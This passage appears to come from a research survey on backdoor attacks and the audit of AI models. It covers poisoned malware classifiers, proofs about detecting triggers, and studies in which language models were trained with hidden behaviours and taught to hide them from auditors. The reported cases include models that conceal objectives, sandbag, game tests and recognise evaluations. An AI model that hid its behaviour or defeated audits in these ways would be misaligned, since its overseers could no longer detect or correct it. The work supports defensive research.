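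An auditor can instead test whether some set of realistic values makes the classifier accept malware. MDR does this by inserting each group's shared values into malicious files. But a positive result does not prove an attack. Many versions of one popular program might share values that also make malware look benign, and MDR would flag them for the same reasons as a poisoned group. To tell the two apart, the company would need other evidence, such as who submitted the files and when, or a comparison with a classifier trained without them.

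Severi, Boboila and colleagues encountered the same distinction. The stealthy trigger they generated for neural networks caused misclassifications even without poisoning, and they treated it as outside the scope of their defence. That is reasonable for research on poisoning, but a company that wants to stop malware has to deal with weaknesses whether or not poisoning caused them.

### Searching for a shortcut that nobody has described

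MDR and the 2024 filter run automatically on the training data, where thousands of files contain the trigger. An auditor who has only the finished model usually has no example of the trigger. Research on shortcuts in image classifiers comes closest to this situation. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the task, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray.

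In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal shortcuts that the user does not know about. They trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In each task, they added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. The labels remained correct, so the method closely resembles clean-label poisoning. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images made the model choose the linked class more than 85% of the time. A normal model did so less than 10% of the time.

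They then compared attribution maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to the answer. The table gives the average similarity between maps for the bone-age task with the tag. Scores from 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, and 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity. The columns are four ways of computing attributions from a network's gradients.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
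|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model and normal model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When the image contained the tag, the maps for the shortcut model highlighted it. But the maps for the normal model highlighted it nearly as much, even though that model did not rely on the tag. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted could easily mistake a normal model for one that uses the shortcut.

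The last row represents an auditor who has no tagged images. With Guided Backprop, the two models' maps were very similar, so the auditor would see nothing wrong. The other methods gave maps that differed more, but Adebayo and colleagues concluded that these maps would not reveal the shortcut either. The maps cannot highlight a tag that is absent from the image, and an auditor would not normally have a sound model for comparison. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

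Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to decide whether dog-breed classifiers were fit for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and only some were warned about possible shortcuts. Participants rated each model from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy), and the table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
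|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw attribution maps rated the shortcut model 3 instead of 4. The maps may have raised some doubts, but not enough for people to reject the model. The only group to reject it had received a warning and used TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names in advance. TCAV therefore helps only an auditor who already suspects the right concept.

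*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It introduces a score for comparing kinds of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and finds that some kinds may be effective. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection, because two models' explanations can differ statistically even if a person who sees only one model's explanations would not notice anything.

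Researchers have also used backdoors to test interpretability tools, since the person who implants the trigger knows the right answer. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) took this approach and noted that attribution tools had often struggled to beat trivial baselines in earlier evaluations. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) used 16 backdoors in an image classifier, four of them with triggers the organisers kept secret until afterwards: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The organisers called this kind of benchmark a basic sanity check. People can recognise and name these objects, whereas a malware trigger might combine an ordinary file size with an ordinary number of sections.

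### Newer tests of what attributions respond to

An experiment in *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the normal model's maps highlighted the tag. The team trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each and did not help tell them apart. In the third, no training images had a watermark.

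The networks in the first condition used the shortcut. Their AUC for telling dogs from cats was 0.92 on images with the same pattern of watermarks, but fell to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. The researchers applied five attribution methods, including Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. They measured how much importance each method gave to the watermarked area compared with the average for the whole image.

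In every training condition, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. Whether a network had learned the shortcut or had been trained with an uninformative watermark explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in importance, while the watermark's presence explained 42% to 72% across all comparisons between conditions.

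Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly respond to bright or sharply outlined parts of an image. To check this, they reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had the high values, which leaves the picture unchanged. Gradient SHAP and one other method then assigned less importance to the watermarked area than to the same area without a watermark.

This is a serious problem for an auditor who reads attribution maps one at a time, but it does not apply directly to MDR. Clark and colleagues ignored the sign of each attribution, so their measure could not show whether the watermark pushed the network towards "dog". MDR keeps only values that push towards benign, compares thousands of files, and then tests the values on malware. That test measures what the classifier does, so it can catch errors in the attributions. The watermark was also a weaker cue than a successful backdoor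 trigger, which can override nearly everything else in a file.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) tests explanations that refer to concepts instead of pixels. The researchers added a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training images, with a different colour for each class. As the networks relied more on the blocks, the importance of real concepts should have fallen along with accuracy on clean images. A method that passes this test would show only that a network relies less on the real content of an image. The auditor would still have to find out what the network uses instead.

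Other recent methods compare attributions automatically, rather than having people inspect each one. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that visual inspection assumes a person can see the shortcut. A network can often tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, when a clinician cannot. The paper's method looks for correlations between attributions to find image regions linked to such an attribute. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) also uses attributions to map where shortcuts occur. Both methods start from an attribute the auditor already considers sensitive, so they can locate a suspected shortcut but are not designed to discover an arbitrary trigger.

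An auditor with access to the training data can also trace a prediction back to particular regions of particular training images, as Bacha and George (2025) do in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. In their experiments, this exposed shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary attribution methods missed. A similar method for malware might trace a missed malicious file back to the benign files that led the classifier to accept it, and to the values those files share. The auditor would first need to find malware that the classifier had labelled benign.

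None of these tests included an attacker who had trained the model to give misleading explanations, which is a different attack from the one in 2021. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that attribution maps can change while a model's predictions stay the same. In the shortcut experiments, attributions often misled people even though nobody had tried to manipulate them.

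## What theory says about chosen and random triggers

Each defence described so far worked against some backdoors and failed against others, but a mathematical proof can cover every attack of a given kind. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives, provided the trigger is random and the backdoor changes the model's behaviour on few enough inputs. This guarantee doesn't cover the 2021 attack, because the attacker chose the trigger.

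### The defence game

Christiano and colleagues describe a two-player game about functions that map a string of bits to 0 or 1. The trigger is one complete input, such as a whole file, instead of a set of feature values. Both players know the class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ that the model comes from, for example all decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and an original function $f$ from the class.
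2. A random draw from $\mathcal{D}$ decides the trigger, $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger but agree with $f$ almost everywhere else:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl(f^*(x) \neq f(x)\bigr) \le \varepsilon, \qquad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*).$$

4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

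The defender can read the function's full description and draw more random inputs, but sees only the labels that this function gives them. A class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

Recognising a trigger when it appears in an input is easier than judging whether a model has a backdoor without seeing the trigger, as MNTD has to. Christiano and colleagues chose the easier task because *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

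### Defence with unlimited computing time

If computing time is unlimited, the outcome depends on the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every possible combination of labels. For example, the class of rules that flag a file if its size falls within some range has a VC dimension of 2. For two files of different sizes, there are ranges that flag both, neither, or either one alone. With three files, no range can flag the smallest and the largest but not the middle one.

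Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest confidence a defender can achieve is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta\bigl(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\bigr)\right)$$

as the VC dimension grows. The symbol $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". Writing $d$ for the VC dimension, the proof gives a method with confidence of at least $1 - 15d\varepsilon$, and shows that no method can guarantee more than $1 - (d-1)\varepsilon/2$, or one half if that is larger. Defence is therefore reliable only when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$. Otherwise, the attacker can use a set of inputs that the class can label in any way and change the answer on the trigger alone. The labels of the other inputs then give no clue to the correct one.

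The defender repeatedly draws a small random sample, labels it with the received function, and learns a new function from those labels to predict the label of the suspicious input. If most of these predictions differ from the received function's output on that input, the defender reports a trigger.

Suppose file sizes are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 kilobytes and the original rule flags nothing. The random trigger is a file size of 437 kilobytes, and the attacker's rule flags files between 436.5 and 437.5 kilobytes, so $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The proof uses samples of about $1/(5\varepsilon)$, or 200 files. About 18% of such samples contain a file in the flagged range. The other 82% contain only files labelled benign, so the defender predicts from them that a 437-kilobyte file is benign. The backdoored rule flags that file, and its disagreement with the vote exposes the trigger. With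 the original rule, the predictions and the answers would always agree.

A larger sample would improve the predictions if all the labels came from the original function. But it would also be more likely to include files on which the backdoored function is wrong.

### Decision trees and circuits

The general voting method can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method works whenever $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The running time of such a method grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Any class that a program can learn efficiently is also efficiently defendable, because a fast learner can replace the slow predictor in the vote.

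For decision trees of polynomial size, the defender can use a much faster method if the inputs are uniformly random bits. The defender follows the suspicious input down the tree and counts how many different bits the tree checks before reaching a leaf, which holds the output. If the count is too high, the defender reports a trigger. This takes about as long as running the tree once.

A leaf reached after $k$ different checks receives $2^{-k}$ of all inputs. A random trigger will probably reach a fairly large leaf in the original tree. If the trigger's leaf in the backdoored tree were also large, the two leaves would have many inputs in common, and the trees would disagree on all of them. The attacker must keep disagreements rare, so the leaf in the backdoored tree has to be small and therefore deep.

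For a tree with 1,000 leaves and a confidence of 95%, the proof sets the limit at 15 checks. It also requires $\varepsilon < \delta^2/s^2$, where $s$ is the number of leaves, so here the two trees must disagree on fewer than one input in 400 million.

Polynomial-size circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, are not efficiently defendable if two cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions). The second is that there is an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator, a program that rewrites circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two circuits with the same behaviour a rewritten version came from.

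In the proof, the original circuit uses a secret key to compute an answer that looks random for every input. The backdoored circuit contains an altered key that works everywhere except on the trigger, and a stored wrong answer for the trigger. Obfuscation hides this change, and the correct answer would look random too, so an efficient defender can do essentially no better than guess. Although the circuits differ on only one input, a defender with unlimited time would almost always win, so the obstacle is computing time rather than missing information.

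### Where the proofs need a random trigger

A prediction in the voting method can fail in two ways. First, the sample may contain an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree. For any trigger, the chance of this in a sample of $m-1$ inputs is at most $(m-1)\varepsilon$, which the proof keeps to one in five.

Second, the prediction may be wrong even when every label in the sample matches the original function. The proof bounds the chance of this error by $d/m$. This step needs a random trigger because $d/m$ is an average over random inputs, and the predictor may be wrong about a few unusual inputs every time. A random trigger will rarely be one of them, but an attacker who chooses the trigger can look for one. Extra votes do not help, because each round repeats the same mistake.

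For example, a classifier might have a rule that detects one strange malicious program that otherwise looks harmless. An attacker could choose that program as the trigger and supply a classifier without the rule. The defender's random samples would almost never include the program, so the defender would predict that it is benign. The backdoored classifier would give the same answer, so the defender would accept the classifier.

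The proof for decision trees also assumes a random trigger at a similar step. A random trigger is unlikely to reach a deep leaf in the original tree, but an attacker could choose one that does. The backdoored tree could then send it to a shallow leaf, where the defender's check would find nothing unusual.

The order of moves also matters. Suppose every function in the class flags exactly one input, and the attacker sees the random trigger before choosing the original function. The attacker can choose an original that flags the trigger and a backdoored function that flags another random input. Whether the defender receives the original or the backdoored function, it will flag one random input, and the input supplied with it will almost always be one it does not flag. The defender can only guess, even though the class has VC dimension 1.

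The greedy method from 2021 picks values that the classifier already associates with benign files, which is the kind of trigger that defeats the vote. Tian and colleagues found that greedy triggers also fooled a clean neural network, so a predictor trained on ordinary files would probably agree with the backdoored model on many of its mistakes. Where the clean classifier also misses the malware, the two functions agree, so the game does not count the case as a backdoor.

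Independent triggers of up to 16 features had no such effect on the clean network, so relearning might expose them, although the theorem does not guarantee it. The defender would need samples without poisoned files, because those files could teach the predictor to treat the trigger as benign. Defence is impossible in the general game if the attacker can choose the trigger, but a particular attack may still be detectable.

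### Malware classifiers and neural networks

Even if triggers were random, the theorems would guarantee little for the EMBER classifiers. Poisoning barely changed their accuracy on clean files, but even a small share of disagreements can rule out a useful guarantee. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, no method can guarantee better than guessing once the VC dimension exceeds 1,000. An ensemble of 100 trees with 11 leaves each can reach that level by splitting the range of a single feature in 1,000 places.

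The faster method applies to a single decision tree whose inputs are uniformly random bits, but EMBER's baseline model combines many trees, and its features are numbers that depend on one another. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar methods would work for other functions that, like tree ensembles, give a constant answer within each region of the input space. On real files, such a method might falsely flag many unusual benign programs.

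Neural networks can imitate logic circuits, so the negative result implies, under the same assumptions, that no efficient defence works for every network of polynomial size. It does not show that a typical trained network cannot be defended. The attacker in the proof writes the function directly, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a construction.

An attacker who can only poison training data has less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training can learn the rule that defines the trigger, a defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples can learn it the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant the backdoor through labels.

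Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together. Both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The proof does not cover the 2021 attack, in which the labels are correct and the information about the trigger is in the altered files. The proof requires the training examples to come from the same distribution as the inputs used to test the backdoor, but the 2021 attacker poisons benign files and later uses the trigger in malware. Still, the trigger is a simple rule, a fixed set of 17 feature values. A defender's difficulty is finding examples of it, which Kaneko's proof assumes are available.

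Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively during training but not elsewhere. They say the flaw in the analogy is that the backdoor's trigger is random, whereas the inputs that cause a deceptive system to stop cooperating would depend on the model and its training. They also doubt that relearning would help, since similar learning produced the problem. They see more promise in methods that examine how a model computes its answer, as the leaf-depth test does.

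### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender may not have to recognise the trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker choose which input to target, but assumes that the attacker does not control the distribution of inputs or their true labels.

Suppose the correct score for an input $x$ between 0 and 10 is $2x + 1$. A suspect model is right almost everywhere but returns 100 for inputs near 3, a region the attacker chose. To find the score for 3, the defender queries the model at two random points, say 6 and 8. The outputs are 13 and 17, and extending the line through them gives 7, the correct score for 3. The defender repeats this with other random points and takes the median, so a few corrupted outputs have little effect on the result.

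With more features, the defender picks two random points on a line with the target input, so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed. The attacker gains nothing by choosing the trigger because the randomness is now in the defender's queries. This method needs only the model's outputs and no new labelled data.

It requires the suspect model to be accurate on most inputs, which the defender can check with a labelled sample. It also requires the correct scores to be close to a linear function, on inputs spread uniformly over a bounded convex region. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that this second condition holds. They also give a version for polynomials, and a method that produces a whole clean model for some functions of random bits, including shallow decision trees.

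Extending a line also magnifies errors. With $n$ features, the basic method guarantees a final error of at most $\Delta$ only if the suspect model's error is at most $\Delta/(20n)$ on most inputs. For 17 features, that limit is $\Delta/340$.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no black-box method of this kind can work for every distribution while using fewer resources than training a new model. If the correct labels follow no pattern, a model's answers on some inputs give no information about the other inputs.

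Malware data does not fit the assumptions well. Real files are not spread evenly over the feature space, and there is no reason to expect their labels to follow a nearly linear rule. An attacker who submits files to a shared platform also influences the data the company collects. Even where the method works, it only gives the answer an acceptable clean model would give, so any weakness that clean classifiers share could remain.

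### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still stand

The impossibility results depend on cryptography, unlike the positive results on voting and decision trees. In 2026, AI systems found new attacks on several cryptographic schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme. One of the undetectable backdoors from 2022 uses digital signatures, but breaking one signature scheme would not rule out using others.

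In late November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on two lattice-based encryption standards. According to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), a panel of cryptographers estimated that the attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ operations. The panel found no new way for conventional computers to break widely used lattice-based cryptography. If that cryptography is secure, one-way functions exist, so the published results do not refute the assumption that they exist.

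It is not settled whether secure obfuscation exists. Christiano and colleagues rely on a 2021 construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai, whose security requires assuming more than the existence of one-way functions. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) reports that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted a warning from the US National Security Agency, and outsiders cannot yet check what those findings affect. If the obfuscation assumption were false, the theorem about circuits would still hold as a conditional statement, but it would no longer show that efficient defence is impossible.

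## How audits of large language models fare against implanted behaviours

An auditor of a large language model usually starts with only the model, whereas the defender in the defence game has a suspicious input to judge. The auditor has to work out whether anyone has trained an undisclosed behaviour into the model. Researchers test auditing tools by planting behaviours themselves and asking an auditor to name them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with 56 models in *AuditBench*. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best additional tool, which did not use the models' internals, raised that to 58.0%. The researchers had trained the models to keep quiet about their behaviour, but not to deceive white-box tools.

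### Tools that read a model's activations

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer of the network it represents each token as a long list of numbers, the activation. Auditors mainly use four kinds of white-box tool to read or change these numbers:

- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features, chosen from a large stock. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable idea, such as government regulation, so an unexpected feature gives the auditor a lead.
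- A steering vector is a list of numbers that the auditor adds to the activations while the model writes. The auditor usually gets it by subtracting the activations for one kind of text from those for another, for example dishonest answers from honest ones.
- The logit lens takes the model's last step, which turns an activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and applies it to an earlier layer. The result is a list of words that the model favours partway through its calculation.
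- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language.

None of these tools computes attributions like those used in the 2021 attack. They describe or alter the network's internal representations, so an attacker who chose a trigger with SHAP would not learn from SHAP how the trigger would appear in a sparse autoencoder's features.

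### How one developer uses them before release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of these models, has about 49 pages on alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. About four of those pages cover white-box analyses, in the part on how reliable the assessment is. Most of the rest concerns behaviour, including an automated audit, monitoring of staff use and a review of training data.

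One threat to an audit's reliability is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests would pass a behavioural audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic checked Mythos 5.2 for evaluation awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tools' readouts link awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored that high, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the audit.

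Anthropic had also used white-box tools on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, describes emotion vectors, which the company obtained by comparing activations on stories about characters with different feelings. Steering the model towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, and steering it towards negative ones reduced them. Another tool turned activations into short written descriptions. Because these descriptions could be made up, the company treated a concept as solid evidence only when it appeared consistently across positions in the text.

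In each of these examples, the auditor looks for something named in advance, such as awareness of a test. A planted behaviour that nobody has described is harder to find. The people who examined attribution maps without knowing which shortcut to look for had the same difficulty.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates planted behaviours from those that arise by accident. One of its main claims is that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low, and it argues for this in less than a page. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company counts misalignment as engineered if someone caused it on purpose, including by poisoning data. Backdoors act only in narrow circumstances, and the same commentary notes that Anthropic is less confident of ruling out severe misalignment of that kind than misalignment that appears across many inputs.

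In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

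The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their text or stop its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

### Building 56 models with a hidden behaviour

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an earlier test with human auditors. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal that objective. Three of four teams who did not know the objective discovered it, using sparse autoencoders among other tools. But in *Auditing games for sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues found that black-box access was not enough for auditors to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

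People cannot repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent, a language model that decides its own next steps and can use tools. To give the agent many models to investigate, they trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which anyone can download, to play a fictitious assistant, PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours.

Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in many conversations, while others appear only in certain circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else, much like a backdoor triggered by the user's employer. Another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

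The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the second, they trained it on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. These documents describe the behaviour instead of giving examples, but a model trained on them adopts it when told that it is PRISM-4.

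Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked. To stop this, an automated system searched for prompts that drew out confessions, and another language model rewrote the answers without the confessions. The milder anti-confession training taught the models to imitate the rewritten answers. The stronger version, a method called KTO, also penalised the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two kinds of anti-confession training produced 56 models.

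The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then offered ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A separate language model counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, so every overall success rate comes from 896 attempts.

### Which tools helped

Three of the black-box tools change the format of the conversation. With text completion, the agent removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. With prefilling, the agent supplies the first words of the reply. Each tool also has a scaffolded version, in which a second language model writes a varied set of prompts and the agent receives all the results together.

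| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

Most of the improvement came from models trained on documents. Scaffolded text completion identified the behaviour in 86.6% of attempts on these models after the milder anti-confession training and 82.6% after the stronger version. These models were trained on plain text, so asking for plain text probably brings out similar material. Models trained on demonstrations showed only a modest benefit, which largely disappeared after the stronger training.

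Results from white-box tools depended even more on how the researchers had trained the model. The table compares the average result for all five tools with the result from ordinary chat.

| How the behaviour was implanted | Anti-confession training | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
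| Demonstrations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Results for individual tools varied widely around the average. In the group where white-box tools helped, steering towards honesty lowered the success rate by 11 points, so the other four tools averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and a steering vector based on confessions did best overall. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

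A sparse autoencoder could still help in particular cases, such as with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 attempts. With the autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about policy, and succeeded in eight. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two scaffolded black-box tools. No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. Scaffolded user sampling worked in at least 14 of 16 attempts on the versions with milder anti-confession training, because the model wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic.

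Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 models, all with the milder anti-confession training, including the model that opposed AI regulation. This makes the comparison slightly uneven and may explain some of the tools' disadvantage on the other models.

The success rates also do not measure how often a tool would raise a false alarm, because every model in the set had a planted behaviour and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A company that audits a model before release has to decide which suspicion to act on, and in most cases there may be nothing to find.

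### Evidence that the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues first judged tools by whether their outputs contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour, but tools that did well on that test often failed to help the agent. This "tool-to-agent gap", as they call it, is one of their main findings.

In two-thirds of the attempts where the plain version of text completion was available, the agent never tried it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway. The scaffolded versions avoided both problems by generating many different prompts without relying on the agent's ideas.

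Other tools sometimes distracted the agent. Petri's summaries helped it recognise models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, raising successes from 17 to 41 out of 64. But successes for a model that puts animal welfare first fell from 60 to 37. Agents that read the summaries questioned that model about a third as often, and half of them asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Steering models towards honesty also created false leads, because the steered models often produced false confessions of misbehaviour.

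Even relevant evidence could be hard to interpret. One model wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the underlying problem. Its sparse autoencoder features referred to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. In another case, the summaries plainly described a model becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent mistook this for flattery.

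A more capable agent might use the same evidence better. Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available in late 2026, so these success rates are a poor guide to the most an auditor could achieve. They do measure how useful a tool is to a particular auditor, which a test of the tool alone would miss. The malware filter MDR doesn't rely on an auditor to interpret the evidence, because a fixed procedure turns SHAP values into a list of files to delete.

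### Concealment from questions and concealment from tools

The stronger anti-confession training made audits harder, including those that used white-box tools. On models trained on demonstrations and then given this training, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone. These results may not show that someone can train a model to evade white-box tools.

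But the training targeted only what the models wrote. The automated system looked for confessions using prompts and prefilled replies, and the researchers corrected the models with examples of better and worse answers. They never used sparse autoencoder features or an activation oracle's answers to change the model so that those tools would be less informative. An attacker trying to defeat a tool would include its output in the training objective, as the adaptive attacker did with MNTD's score.

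White-box tools could become less effective without any such design. The agent normally uses them to form a suspicion and then checks it by talking to the model. If the model has learned to reveal less in conversation, that check becomes harder even when the activations still contain a clue. The training may also have changed the activations as a side effect. Sheshadri and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

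The same 14 behaviours were much easier to find when they were implanted by training on documents than by training on demonstrations.

### Traces left by narrow training

One reason for these differences is that training a model on a single subject can leave a mark unrelated to the behaviour itself. In *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces in activation differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared models before and after they had received a planted behaviour. They used text that had nothing to do with the behaviour and averaged the difference in activations:

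$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(h_{\text{after}}(x_i) - h_{\text{before}}(x_i)\bigr).$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is the activation for text $x_i$. Adding a multiple of $\delta$ to the model's activations while it generated text often made it write about the subject of the training. An AI agent with this information identified the subject much more accurately than one that could only prompt the model. Minder and colleagues also found that mixing in unrelated training data weakened the trace, even with only one unrelated example for every ten on the subject.

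Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how far such results depend on the training recipe. They trained small models, of about a billion parameters each, to show one of three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. The models showed the behaviour on at most 1% of unrelated prompts, so in practice these were backdoors triggered by a topic.

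The researchers used seven training methods and adjusted each one so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Sheshadri and colleagues had not controlled for this, so their models trained on documents may have been easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations just because they showed the behaviour more often.

The results still varied widely after frequency was matched. The most realistic method, which the researchers call integrated training, put the behaviour in the data for a normal stage of the model's development instead of adding it afterwards. That stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Models trained this way were usually among the hardest to interpret.

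Copying a behaviour into a second model made it even harder to find. The researchers had a trained "teacher" model answer questions, then used its answers to train a "student" built on a different base model. The table gives the share of attempts in which an investigator using an activation oracle correctly named the behaviour.

| Model | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
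| Models with integrated training | 10.8% |
| Students of teachers trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models are easy to read partly because their training text has an unnatural style. A student model doesn't pick up that style because it learns from answers in its teacher's normal style. This resembles the logic of the greedy malware trigger. However, the researchers wanted harder and more realistic tests for auditors, and did not adjust any model in response to what a tool revealed. Someone intent on hiding a behaviour could make that kind of adjustment by training several versions and keeping the least readable one.

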